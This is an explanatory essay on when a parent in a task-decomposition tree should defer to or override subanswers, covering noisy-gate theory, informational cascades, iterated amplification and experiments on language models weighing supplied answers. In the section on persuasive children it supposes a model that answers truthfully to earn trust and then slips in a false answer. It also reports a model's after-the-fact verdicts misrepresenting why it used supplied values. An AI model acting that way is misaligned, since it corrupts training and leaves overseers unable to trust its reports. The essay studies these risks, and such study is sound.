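When each parent takes the majority of its children's answers, the tree's final answer can be more accurate than its leaves, but no more accurate than the last parent's vote count. If parents miscount too often, the tree can fail completely. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this problem in 1952, when he asked how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. In his model, a gate takes a few inputs that are each 0 or 1, computes an output, and sometimes flips it by mistake. A parent that takes the majority of three yes-or-no subanswers behaves like a gate with three inputs.

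Such a gate helps only if ε is below one sixth. If three children are each right 51 percent of the time, one point better than chance, their majority is right about 51.5 percent of the time, so voting multiplies their advantage over chance by 1.5. A parent that flips the result with probability ε multiplies the advantage by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 1/6 this factor is two thirds, which cancels the gain from voting. When ε is above 1/6, accuracy falls towards 50 percent as levels are added, even if every leaf is perfect.

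Careless voting can also do harm well below the threshold. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) works through the case of ε = 0.1, where a vote helps only if each child's error is above about 15 percent. Three children that are each right 95 percent of the time would leave their parent right only 89 percent of the time.

*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) shows that one sixth is also the limit for computing in general. If three-input gates fail at that rate or higher, arrangements in which each gate feeds one other gate cannot reliably compute every function, whether or not the gates take majorities. Below one sixth, every function has an arrangement that computes it reliably. Von Neumann's proof covered only failure rates below 0.0073.

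Their positive result assumes that every gate fails at exactly the known rate. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable". If some gates may fail less often, the proofs available in 1991 guaranteed success only for failure rates up to about 0.084. The owner of a decomposition tree is unlikely to know any worker's error rate exactly, so the lower figure is the safer guide.

The limit also changes with the number of inputs. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Evans and Pippenger, 1998) gives a limit of about 0.089 for NAND, a standard two-input gate. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives the exact limit for every odd number of inputs. Sun's formula for a single majority vote gives 0.233 for five inputs and 0.271 for seven. All these figures are for yes-or-no values, but many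 subanswers have more possible values. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) covers that case.

The proof of the positive result suggests a way to combine the two kinds of tree. Before each computing step, Hajek and Weller replace every input with the majority of many independent copies. Suppose the earlier three-level tree has yes-or-no subanswers, and each parent gives each of its three subquestions to three separate workers and takes the majority answer. With a 1 percent error in each vote, accuracy at the root rises from 0.669 to 0.938, and the person who is right 75 percent of the time should defer again. But the tree grows from 27 leaves to 729.

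All of this assumes that errors are independent. Shared errors help a parent that needs every subanswer to be right, but they hurt one that relies on a vote. Suppose each child is wrong 20 percent of the time, but half of those errors come from questions on which every child is wrong. A parent that counts three votes without mistakes is still wrong 13 percent of the time, and no number of votes or levels can bring that below 10 percent. Children that are copies of one model are likely to share errors.

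### What a bare verdict leaves out

A majority tree also loses information at every parent, even when no node makes a mistake. A parent passes up "yes" whether its children voted 2–1 or 3–0 in favor, so the next parent receives the same answer in both cases.

Engineers who design sensor networks have measured this loss. In a relay tree, the leaves are sensors that each send a yes or no about the same question, such as whether a signal is present. Relay nodes combine the messages they receive into a single yes or no, and the root makes the final decision. *Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees* (Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2011) works out how fast the error at the root falls as the number of sensors grows in the simplest version, where each relay has two children.

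A relay that receives only two messages has no majority to follow when they conflict. It can answer yes if either child does, which makes missed signals rarer but false alarms more common, or answer yes only if both do, which has the opposite effect. The best rule reduces whichever error is currently larger. If every sensor has a 10 percent chance of each kind of error, the first relays answer yes if either child does. This cuts missed signals to 1 percent but raises false alarms to 19 percent. The relays above them answer yes only if both children do, which cuts false alarms to 3.6 percent and raises missed signals to 2 percent.

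The error therefore falls about once every two levels. Adding two levels quadruples the number of sensors but only roughly squares the error. If all the sensors reported directly to the root, quadrupling their number would raise the error to the fourth power. With 16 sensors that are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the relay tree gets about 0.2 percent of decisions wrong, while a direct vote of all 16 gets about 0.003 percent wrong.

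*Detection Performance in Balanced Binary Relay Trees with Node and Link Failures* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2012) compares several layouts. Direct reporting is the most accurate. Trees of limited height lose comparatively little accuracy, while trees that keep getting taller as they grow lose much more. Relays with more than two children can take a majority vote, and *Error Probability Bounds for M-ary Relay Trees* (2012) shows that this is the best rule when each relay has an odd number of children, but not when the number is even.

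The 2012 analysis of failures also covers relays and links that fail to deliver messages. The error at the root keeps shrinking at its normal rate only if these failures become rarer very quickly towards the root. A relay has to be roughly as dependable as the whole subtree below it. The result doesn't directly apply to a parent that misreports its children's answers, because the failures are missing messages rather than wrong ones. Still, it's a good reason to put the most dependable workers near the root.

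Relays have no evidence of their own, so they have no basis for overriding their children's answers. They could, however, report more than a verdict. If a parent reports "yes, by two to one", the worker above it can recover much of the information that a plain "yes" leaves out.

### When sensible deference stops learning

Parents in a decomposition tree often know something of their own, which can be lost when they defer to their children. Suppose each worker in a chain passes the same question to one child. Working alone, each would be right 65 percent of the time, and their evidence is independent. A parent loses no accuracy by copying its child, because the two are equally accurate. But if every parent copies, the root is right 65 percent of the time whether the chain has two workers or 25. A majority vote among 25 such workers would be right about 94 percent of the time.

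Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, show that this can happen even when people see every earlier decision and reason perfectly. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private clue that is right with probability p, and sees earlier people's choices but not their clues.

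The first person follows their clue. The second can work out that clue from the first person's choice, and makes the same choice if their own clue agrees. If it doesn't, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin. Suppose the first two both adopt. A third person with a clue against adopting still does best to adopt, because the two earlier choices together outweigh one clue. The third person would have adopted with either clue, so the fourth person learns nothing from their choice. The fourth and everyone after them are therefore in the same position as the third. Economists call this an informational cascade.

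Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. If p is 0.65, the first two people start one 77 percent of the time, and the cascade that eventually forms is wrong about 31 percent of the time. The line therefore ends up right 69 percent of the time, barely better than the 65 percent that one person achieves alone. Even when p is 0.80, the cascade is wrong one time in seven. This happens without anyone in the line making an error of judgment. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of this research, explains that a person in a cascade adds nothing to the public pool of information.

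This shows a drawback of deference that the single-child rule doesn't account for. The rule minimizes the error in one parent's answer, but that answer is also evidence for the worker above. An override can be a mistake for the parent and still be useful to others, because it reveals what the parent knew.

People seem to override more than their own accuracy would justify. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), which reports an experiment on social learning, cites Weizsäcker's 2010 review of earlier experiments, in which he found that people follow their private information more often than is best for them. People can also do worse by following others too much. The same paper describes a game in which four people move at a time, and participants would have done much better by ignoring those who moved before them.

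A parent can also keep private knowledge in circulation without overriding its child. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one where people can see earlier clues as well as choices. The two versions run the same way until a cascade begins. After that, people who see the clues keep learning, and enough contrary clues will eventually change what they do. A parent can share its own clue in this way by returning its child's answer together with the answer it would have given alone. It keeps the accuracy it gains from deferring, and the next parent has two pieces of evidence instead of one.

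Very strong evidence can also break a cascade. *Social Learning with Questions* (2018) describes earlier proofs that if private clues can be arbitrarily strong, someone will eventually get one that outweighs everything before it, and learning resumes. This favours selective override, since a parent with unusually good evidence should act on it even when many earlier answers agree on something else.

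All this matters more when parents know things their children don't. Copies of one model that have read the same text lose little by deferring to each other, but a parent loses more by deferring if it has a document that the child never saw.

### What the child should send back

Cascades are a reason for children to return more than an answer, but returning only the answer keeps the parent's context short. Once a child in Yang and colleagues' recursive model has an answer, the system adds it to the parent's context and deletes everything else the child wrote. In the Go experiment, the model never had to read more than 54 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) at once, compared with 16,356 for the version that reasoned in a single sequence.

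Yang and colleagues accept that mistakes in subtasks may spread and corrupt the final answer, especially in deep trees. They point out that mistakes can also spread in a single chain of reasoning of the same length. They also argue that deleting a child's working is a "partial mitigation", because errors in the working then can't affect the child's siblings or parent.

The argument is plausible, but it covers only errors that the child catches. Suppose the child first misreads the pouch as four feet deep, notices the mistake, and returns 12 inches. Deleting the child's working keeps the parent from seeing the wrong figure and using it by accident. If the child doesn't notice and returns four feet, the error reaches the parent anyway, and the parent has lost the text that might have exposed it.

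On searches longer than any in training, the recursive model reproduced the correct Go search 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the single-sequence version. This might be partly because stray errors stayed contained, but short contexts may also be easier to learn from. Yang and colleagues didn't measure the two effects separately, so the experiments don't settle how much deletion helps.

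A parent that can't check a child's reasoning loses little if the system deletes that reasoning, and may avoid some confusion. If the parent can check the reasoning, one compromise is for the child to return only its answer, its source and any vote count.

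## When the parent is weaker than the tree: how overriding limits amplification

In amplification, the child is a model that answers the subquestions, and the parent is a person who combines its answers. The model improves with each round of training, while the person stays the same. Eventually the person knows less than the model about most questions but still decides the final answer.

### How iterated amplification works

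*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to train a model on tasks that no person can do or judge alone. One example is comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person's judgment might be far from the best one, and it takes ten years to get data on how such designs work out.

Their method, iterated amplification, has four steps:

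1. A person receives a question and asks the model a subquestion, such as which design costs less. After a set number of subquestions, the person answers the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person, both in choosing subquestions and in turning subanswers into an answer.
3. This imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the first model's help.
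4. The first model trains on those questions and final answers, so it learns to give directly an answer that previously took several steps.

The steps run in parallel and repeat. At first the model answers at random, so its subanswers are useless. The person can still answer some easy questions alone, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the model's answers to work out slightly harder questions, and the model learns to copy those answers too.

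The person splits each question only once, and each of the model's subanswers replaces the part of the tree that would lie below it. After many rounds, one subanswer may approximate the work of an enormous team, but the parent can't inspect that work. Training discards the decomposition, and the model may reach its answers in a completely different way.

There is also nothing outside the process to correct a bad override, because the only standard for a good answer is how the person combines the subanswers.

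The method can continue only while the person and the model together do better than the model alone, so training stalls if overrides cancel that improvement. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement can be small and inefficient, since the model can still learn from ten copies of itself that together do only 10 percent better than one.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks. A hard-coded algorithm, which they call the expert, played the person's part.

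| Task | How the expert splits a question | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an item through up to 63 steps of a fixed reshuffling | Ask where it is after half the steps, then where that position leads after the other half | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined from other variables | Look up the definition, ask for the two variables in it, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Find the label that a group of connected points shares | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
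| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first point on the path, ask for the distance from there, then add one | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, ask for both sums, then add them | 10,000 |

The model trained by amplification learned all five tasks. It needed at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. Amplification required tens of thousands of decompositions from the expert, while the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

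In the reshuffling task, the team of imitator and model was always more accurate than the model that learned from it. The team's accuracy at each level of difficulty was slightly lower than the model's accuracy one level down, because the team needed several correct subanswers at once. Errors therefore built up with depth, but slowly enough for training to succeed.

The expert usually combined the subanswers it received, but it could reject some of them. In the network task, it asked the model for the first point on the path and checked whether that point was next to the start. If not, it returned a question mark, the symbol it used whenever subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. When the question was which point came first, it compared two candidates, one of which was sometimes a neighbour picked at random. If only one candidate was next to the start, it returned that one. If both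 were, it asked the model how far away each was and returned the closer one.

These checks used facts that the expert could look up, and the lookups always returned the truth. The expert saw only the small pieces of the network it asked about, and it had no opinion about the length of a path or the result of 50 reshuffles. Apart from the questions it could settle by lookup, its parent knowledge was close to zero, so it had no belief that could override a subanswer.

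The experiments therefore show that a model can learn from a parent that almost always defers, provided the parent splits questions and combines answers correctly. They don't show what happens when the parent has beliefs, as a person comparing transit designs would. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

### What blind overriding costs

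A toy model with invented numbers shows what a parent with beliefs could do to the process. Suppose the person is right 60 percent of the time when working alone, and the model has already learned to match that. In each round, the team of person and model makes half as many errors as the model did before. But in a share w of cases, chosen without regard to who is right, the person ignores the subanswers and gives their own answer. The model then learns the results perfectly, so its new error rate is

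(1 − w) × (old error ÷ 2) + w × 0.40

| Round | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.824 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.850 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.864 | 0.733 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.867 | 0.733 |

The table gives the model's accuracy after each round. If the person never overrides, accuracy gets arbitrarily close to 1 with enough rounds. If they override one case in five, it settles at about 0.87, and if they override half, it settles at about 0.73, no matter how many more rounds are run.

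At the 0.87 limit, the team would be right 93 percent of the time if the person always used the subanswers. Replacing a fifth of the team's answers with ones that are right 60 percent of the time lowers this to 87 percent, which is the model's own accuracy, so the model can no longer improve by learning from the team.

The error rate at the limit is 0.8w ÷ (1 + w), so even rare overrides matter to anyone who wants a very reliable model. Overriding 5 percent of cases caps accuracy at about 0.96. In the toy model, the cap lifts as soon as the person stops overriding, and the error starts halving again.

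The best amount of overriding also changes during training. Suppose the model starts out right only 10 percent of the time. In the first round, a person who follows the subanswers is right 55 percent of the time, so they should override everything and get 60 percent. In the next round, following the subanswers gives 80 percent, so they should stop overriding. The early override makes little difference in the long run, since accuracy after five rounds is 97.5 percent with it and 97.2 percent without it. Continuing to override once it no longer helps does far more damage than skipping it in the first round.

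The halving is an assumption. Real gains might shrink or stop for other reasons, and then full deference wouldn't lead to perfect accuracy either.

### Overriding only the errors

Overrides have the opposite effect when the parent overrides only wrong answers. Suppose the person catches half of the team's wrong answers, never overrides a right one, and supplies a correct replacement 60 percent of the time. Each round then removes 65 percent of the error instead of 50 percent, and accuracy after five rounds is 0.998. Even if only one replacement in five were correct, the model would still improve faster than with full deference. For these overrides, the parent's ability to spot errors matters much more than its ability to answer the question.

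False alarms limit this benefit. Suppose the person also overrides 2 percent of the right answers by mistake, and 40 percent of those replacements are wrong. The model is then more accurate than under full deference for the first four rounds, but falls behind in the fifth and settles at about 0.988. Overriding helps only while the team's answers are wrong more than about 2.6 percent of the time. Below that rate, false alarms introduce more errors than correct overrides remove. For overriding to keep helping, the parent would have to become more precise as the tree improved, even as the questions moved further beyond its ability.

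### Can a weak parent tell which answers are wrong?

People who discuss HCH online disagree about this, partly because they imagine different people inside it. In one version, the human is a hired worker with good intentions, a short time to think and their own judgment. In another, the "human" makes no judgments while answering and only looks up the right entry in a list that a safety team wrote in advance. The list covers perhaps 100 million possible questions, with subquestions for each and code to combine the answers. In a third version, between these two, a worker follows a manual that the team has written and tested.

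The hired worker can override anything, but the table can reject a subanswer only where its designers planned for that, as the 2018 expert did with its check for neighbouring points. The researcher who proposed these three versions doubted that the hired worker's common sense would keep a growing system safe, and wanted safety to depend more on the design team's preparation.

One objection was that a table loses an important advantage of human judgment, the ability to cope with problems nobody foresaw. A person can understand a question with a typo in it, but the table fails unless someone has entered the misspelled version. The researcher replied that the designers could add such versions automatically, along with a thousand sanity checks, but agreed that they would still need a way to correct every kind of mistake. A fixed procedure can therefore keep w at zero only by giving up the overrides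 that would catch unexpected errors.

One critic of HCH, drawing on experience in growing organisations, makes the more serious objection that someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake probably can't identify someone else who can. Asking more workers doesn't help, because the person at the top must still decide which of them to believe.

A defender of HCH replied that HCH doesn't need to be efficient, so it could spend more than 99 percent of its effort on catching mistakes. The person at the top could pass the whole question to many teams, have other teams criticise their work, and ask at every step whether anyone had misunderstood. The critic answered that the person would have to know which safeguards to ask for. Someone who doesn't already know what a safeguard should catch won't discover that it's missing by watching the system work.

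The defender was fairly confident that a hand-picked team with access to its own HCH would find the necessary safeguards within a couple of weeks, and the critic thought this was roughly where they disagreed. The defender was less sure about iterated amplification, which can't support such elaborate structures.

The critic makes a good argument against relying on selective override, but it doesn't support overriding in general. If a parent can't tell sound answers from impressive ones, its overrides are blind and hold back training as they do in the toy model. The defender is right that some errors are visible without expertise. A parent can notice that two children contradict each other, or that a route starts at a point that isn't next to the start. These checks don't help when every child makes the same plausible mistake.

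### Taking subanswers on faith

There was a similar disagreement about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a human judge decides between them. In his post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski asks whether debate can work without decomposition trees. In the comments, Rohin Shah separates two versions of the hypothesis behind such trees. In the strong version, a person can answer any question either directly or by splitting it up and combining the subanswers correctly. The weak version requires only that a tree exist whose answers a person could verify when shown it, assuming for each answer above the leaves that its subanswers are correct.

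Iterated amplification needs the strong version because the person does the splitting, but in both versions the parent takes the subanswers as given. Demski is uneasy about a similar assumption in debate, where the judge is supposed to accept claims about huge computations until someone disproves them. He would prefer a judge who evaluates each claim on its merits. He accepts that this may limit debate to problems whose solutions the judge can check directly, leaving out those that need an exponentially large tree.

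Shah tried to show that Demski's own assumptions imply the weak hypothesis. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it. Shah used this assumption to build a tree, but the judge had to take on faith the leaves that named the best defeater to an argument. Demski objected that the hypothesis requires leaves a person can verify. Shah replied that the leaves taken on faith would be true if both debaters played as well as possible.

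Demski agreed that a judge with access to such a debate would in effect have a way to verify them, but he rejected the rest of the argument. His counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch on a particular day. The true answer might be fish, but no argument could establish it. Shah eventually conceded that Demski's assumptions don't seem to imply the weak hypothesis.

Shah's reason for trusting those leaves was that a judge can accept a claim without checking it if a capable opponent would have exposed it had it been false. In iterated amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion and nobody tries to refute the answer, so the parent has much less reason to accept it unchecked.

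The exchange also suggests that a parent should name the subanswer it rejects when it overrides. Demski imagines one debater who argues step by step that 2 + 2 is 4. The other claims that it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less, but never says which of the first debater's steps is wrong. The second debater can support each false argument with another, so the debate could go on indefinitely. Shah prefers rules that make each side examine the other's argument. A parent that overrides by only stating a different conclusion is like the second debater.

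### When the tree already knows what the parent knows

Christiano's post *Towards formalizing universality* offers a condition under which full deference would be justified. He wanted to define what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another, so that he could ask whether a system of people and models understands everything that a simpler computation does. He calls the relation epistemic dominance. With the tree as the better-informed side and the parent as the other, the tree dominates if

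𝔼[X | Φ(tree, parent)] = 𝔼[tree's estimate of X | Φ(tree, parent)]

Here 𝔼 is the expectation of whoever is judging the tree and the parent, such as the tree's owner. X is any bounded quantity, and Φ is any fact about what the tree and the parent believe, within some technical limits. Suppose the tree puts the depth of a kangaroo's pouch at 12 inches and the parent puts it at 30. If the owner still expects the truth to be around 12 after hearing both figures, and would defer to the tree in the same way on every other question, then the tree dominates the parent. The parent's belief adds nothing to the tree's, so the owner can't expect overriding to help.

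This is a much stronger condition than being right more often. In the earlier two-answer example with r at 0.80, c at 0.65 and independent errors, the child's chance of being right falls to about 68 percent when the two disagree. The parent should still follow the child, but the child doesn't dominate, because the parent's disagreement is evidence that the child is wrong. Dominance also rules out any group of questions on which a confident parent would do better than the tree, since Φ can include the parent's confidence. Where dominance holds, the parent loses nothing by preemption in the philosophers' sense, because its own reasons wouldn't have changed the answer.

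Dominance depends on who is judging, because the dominating side must know any fact the judge knows. One commenter objected that no system could then dominate from the viewpoint of someone who had just thought up a random number, and wanted this requirement relaxed. Christiano calls his definition preliminary and hopes for one that doesn't depend on the judge.

The requirement is hard to meet in a decomposition tree because a child sees only its subquestion. From the parent's viewpoint, the child can't dominate on any matter where the parent's extra information is relevant. The parent can bring the child closer to dominance by sending that information down with the subquestion. The child can then take it into account, and the parent has less reason to override.

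Christiano also discusses which computations would be hard to dominate. This matters when the parent and its helpers have to judge a child. If the child draws conclusions from a few axioms, the parent and its helpers can test whether those axioms explain known data, then follow the deductions themselves. He worries more about methods that have a clear record of success but work for unclear reasons.

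### A persuasive child that is wrong

A record of true answers is weak protection against a child that is trying to mislead, though it is good evidence about an honest one. A child with aims of its own could answer truthfully until people trusted it, then exploit that trust with a false answer. Its measured reliability would be excellent until then, and if the parent fully deferred to it, the false answer would enter the next round of training.

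Other failures can occur without bad intent. In an example he admits is a little absurd, Demski describes an AI that suggests routes for a travelling salesman to a person who approves any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distance. Training would favour those words even if nobody intended it, and a parent that always deferred would accept every such route.

Blind overriding can introduce many more errors than it corrects. Suppose a tree is right on 95 questions out of 100 and gives a persuasive wrong answer on the other five, while the parent is right 60 percent of the time on both kinds. If the parent overrides everything, it corrects three of the five wrong answers and ruins 38 right ones. This is worthwhile only if each persuasive wrong answer does more than about 13 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If the harm is that great, the owner would do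 better not to use the tree for those questions.

The 60 percent figure also depends on the persuasion not working on the parent. The parent is more likely to resist it if the parent writes down its own answer before reading the child's. If the two answers differ, the parent can then check the distance or the source, which is much safer than automatically using its own answer.

The parent also has more reason to override a child on questions of value. Suppose a child recommends the cheaper transit design because the child gives little weight to the people who would lose their bus route. A person who rejects that recommendation may know less than the child about costs and passenger numbers, but is no less reliable about which trade-offs they accept. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn such judgments from how the person combines subanswers. If the person always accepted the child's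 recommendation, the model couldn't learn that the person disagreed.

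## How language models treat an answer that contradicts their own

A language model in the parent's position won't necessarily follow the rule that minimizes error. The most controlled evidence about what models do comes from experiments in which researchers give a model a single answer, usually one they made up, and record how it responds. These experiments don't use decomposition trees, since the model hasn't split a question and has no set of subanswers to combine. But the model still has to choose between its own answer and the one it was given, as a parent does, and the researchers know which answer is right.

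### Producing, checking and using an answer

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models with about 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. In three separate tasks, each model answered a set of questions on its own, judged whether a proposed answer to each question was correct, and answered the same questions after a user or a software tool had supplied the proposed answer.

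Kawada and Kellis also measured how probable the model considered each proposed answer before seeing it. Suppose a parent thinks its own answer is nine times as likely as the one its child returns. Under Bayes' rule, the parent should switch only if the child's answer provides evidence stronger than nine to one in its favor. To describe what models do instead, they estimate a prior weight, the power to which the model raises those odds before considering the new answer. A weight of 1 is rational, and a weight of 0 means the model ignores its earlier opinion.

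On arithmetic problems with several steps, the weight that nine models gave their own answers fell between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a parent is 90 percent sure of its own, which is odds of nine to one. If a child that is right 80 percent of the time disagrees, its answer is worth only four to one, so the parent should keep its own. But a weight of 0.4 shrinks the parent's odds to about 2.4 to one, so it will switch even if it judges the child's reliability perfectly.

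The weight also depends on how the answer arrives. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when the answer came in a user's message, but from 0.00 to 0.44 when it came as tool output. So the same parent might override a child's subanswer when it looks like a message and defer to it when the software presents it as a tool result. All nine models also adopted wrong answers more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. A child can therefore gain influence by mentioning a calculation, whether or not it did one. These results come from arithmetic, and the advantage of tools reversed for two Llama models when the researchers included other kinds of problem.

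The models were especially likely to accept their own usual mistakes. For each question, Kawada and Kellis compared the model's most common wrong answer with other wrong answers about equally far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B, which on average rejected wrong answers most often, accepted its usual mistake 65 percent of the time and the others only 6 percent of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their usual mistakes 99 percent of the time and the others about 65 percent of the time. A child that runs on the same model as its parent will often make these mistakes.

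A parent with several subanswers may also be swayed by their order. When the researchers gave models two messages, the later one tended to count for more, and a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. If the messages come from independent sources, their order shouldn't matter and the second should count in full. The models largely discounted exact repeats, which is sensible because a repeat adds no evidence.

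### When a supplied answer helps

The formula for the reliability frontier, given earlier, comes from comparing a parent's accuracy with and without a subanswer. G is its accuracy without one (the parent knowledge, c), P⁺ is its accuracy after a right one, and P⁻ is its accuracy after a wrong one. With a child of reliability r, a parent that sees the subanswers has an accuracy of

r × P⁺ + (1 − r) × P⁻ = P⁻ + r × (P⁺ − P⁻)

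Seeing the subanswer helps if this is greater than G. If the parent does better after right subanswers than after wrong ones, that happens when

r > (G − P⁻) ÷ (P⁺ − P⁻)

The right-hand side is the frontier. The formula assumes that the parent treats subanswers the same way however reliable the child is, which is reasonable if the parent has no information about the child's record. A parent that learns to rely less on an unreliable child will have different values of P⁺ and P⁻ for that child.

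Kawada and Kellis estimated the frontier for the nine models on arithmetic, using near misses, or wrong answers close to the right one. On questions that a model almost never got right alone, a near miss raised accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 percent. A likely reason is that seeing one number can make nearby numbers more probable, including the right one. On questions that a model always got right alone, a near miss cut accuracy from 100 to 41 percent.

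The frontier was below zero for eight of the nine models on questions they got right 10 percent of the time, so those models would have benefited even from a child that always returned near misses. The frontier rose as questions got easier for the model, and for four models it passed 1 before their accuracy reached 80 percent. Above 1, even a child that is always right would lower the parent's accuracy.

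A rational parent can't expect to lose accuracy by seeing a subanswer, since it can always ignore the subanswer. A frontier above 1 therefore comes from how the model uses the subanswer. Gemma-4-31B lost up to 26 percentage points of accuracy compared with a rational parent that starts with the same beliefs, and Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 21.

Even so, looking at a fairly reliable child's answer was usually better than not looking. The researchers considered a source that is right 80 percent of the time and otherwise returns near misses, and spread the questions evenly over the range that each model got right 10 to 90 percent of the time. Always consulting the source beat never consulting it for every model. Always consulting it did at most 9.5 percentage points worse than consulting it only where it helped, while never consulting it did 18 to 35 points worse. When they extended the comparison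 to all their questions, including very easy and very hard ones, never consulting the source did better for Gemma-4-31B, though that estimate relies on extrapolation.

A parent can consult its child without deferring to it, so this result doesn't favour deference as clearly as it seems to. The parent may override the child's answer, or use it as a clue and return something else. A parent that always defers has a P⁺ of 1 and a P⁻ of 0, so its accuracy is r.

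Two invented parents, each right 65 percent of the time alone, show the difference. The first, from the earlier frontier example, is right 95 percent of the time after a right subanswer and 40 percent after a wrong one. With a child that is right 80 percent of the time, its accuracy rises to 84 percent, compared with 80 percent if it always copied the child. The second is right 90 percent of the time after a right subanswer and 10 percent after a wrong one. With the same child, its accuracy rises to only 74 percent, so it would do better to copy the child every time. Both parents should use the child's answer, but only the first should be able to override it. The comparison by Kawada and Kellis is therefore a good argument against ignoring a child that is right 80 percent of the time, but it doesn't settle whether a model should be allowed to override one.

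### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Kawada and Kellis used logic puzzles to test whether models act on their own checks. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the model has to assign true or false to each letter so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going down the list.

When the models had room to show their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90 percent of the wrong solutions they were asked to judge, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73 percent. But when the researchers offered the same solutions as suggestions, the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the wrong solutions, although it had rejected them all when asked to judge them.

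These figures may overstate how well the models can check, because the test with working contained only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would score perfectly. On a fairer test, which asked about individual conditions, eleven models scored between 67 and 100 percent, where guessing would score 50. The models still checked solutions much better than their use of them would suggest.

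The models judged and used the solutions in separate trials, so they answered without seeing their own rejections. A parent that has just written "this breaks the third condition" might behave differently. Copying a wrong solution also barely lowers accuracy when the model would have failed anyway. Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6 percent of the puzzles alone. Copying would do more harm in a tree, because the parent passes the wrong solution up as if it were sound when it could have reported that it had no answer.

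The same gap appeared in physics and biology problems. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task where the model's checks were informative, the model adopted more than 80 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected. Most models did little to work out their answers, and ten of the twelve typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens available.

Gemma-4-31B was the exception. On circuit and gene-reading problems, it adopted 93 percent of wrong answers when it had to reply at once. When it could write before answering, it adopted 45 percent in the third of trials where it wrote least and 21 percent in the third where it wrote most. The trials may have differed in other ways, so the extra writing may not have caused the extra overrides. Still, the results suggest that testing a parent on one-line replies is a poor way to measure what the same model could do with more writing.

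A parent's comments on a subanswer may also be a poor guide to why the parent used it. Before answering 60 arithmetic questions, Llama-3.1-8B called the supplied value correct on 58 of them, but it then used only 28 of the values. When the researchers altered the model's internal state so that it used none of the values, its verdicts before answering stayed the same. Asked again after answering, it called all 60 values incorrect. Because these later verdicts matched what the model had done, someone reading the record might mistake them for the reason it didn't use the values.

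### How a model can be both stubborn and easily moved

People often find models stubborn, which is surprising if models give too little weight to their own earlier opinions. Kumaran and colleagues explain this with the experiment on city latitudes described earlier. In some versions, the model can see its first answer when it receives the adviser's, while in others the researchers have replaced it with "xx". The model's only memory of the exchange is the text it is given, so this removes the first answer completely, which would be impossible with a person.

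When the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 85.0 percent of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2 percent of the time if it was visible. Some of the changes to hidden answers were ordinary inconsistency, since the averages imply that the model changed about 12 percent of hidden answers even without advice. It never changed a visible answer without advice.

Seeing its own first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it contained no new information. Psychologists call this tendency to favor one's earlier choice a choice-supportive bias.

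Language models' tendency to give in to a contradicting answer is clearest when their own first answer is hidden from them. In that condition, Gemma 3 12B kept its answer only when it was far more confident than an ideal observer would need to be.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which an ideal observer keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma 3 12B kept its answer more often than not |
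|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right 50 percent of the time on two-option questions is no better than a coin toss, so its opinion should have no effect. Yet the model usually abandoned answers in which it had been 70 percent confident, even though the message stated that 50 percent was random chance.

Across all adviser accuracies, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. In the earlier example, where the model's confidence should fall from 75 to 56 percent, a fall 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 27 percent, and the model would wrongly switch answers. Advice that agreed with the model had only about 1.1 times the proper effect, so the model wasn't simply overweighting all advice.

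The model therefore gives too much weight to contradiction, but it also becomes too confident when it can see its earlier answer. In Gemma 3 27B, a larger version, these two errors almost cancelled. After opposing advice, its confidence in its first answer was on average 34 points too low when that answer was hidden, but less than one point too high when it was visible. It may still judge individual answers poorly, because the average can be right even if the model is too confident on some questions and not confident enough on others.

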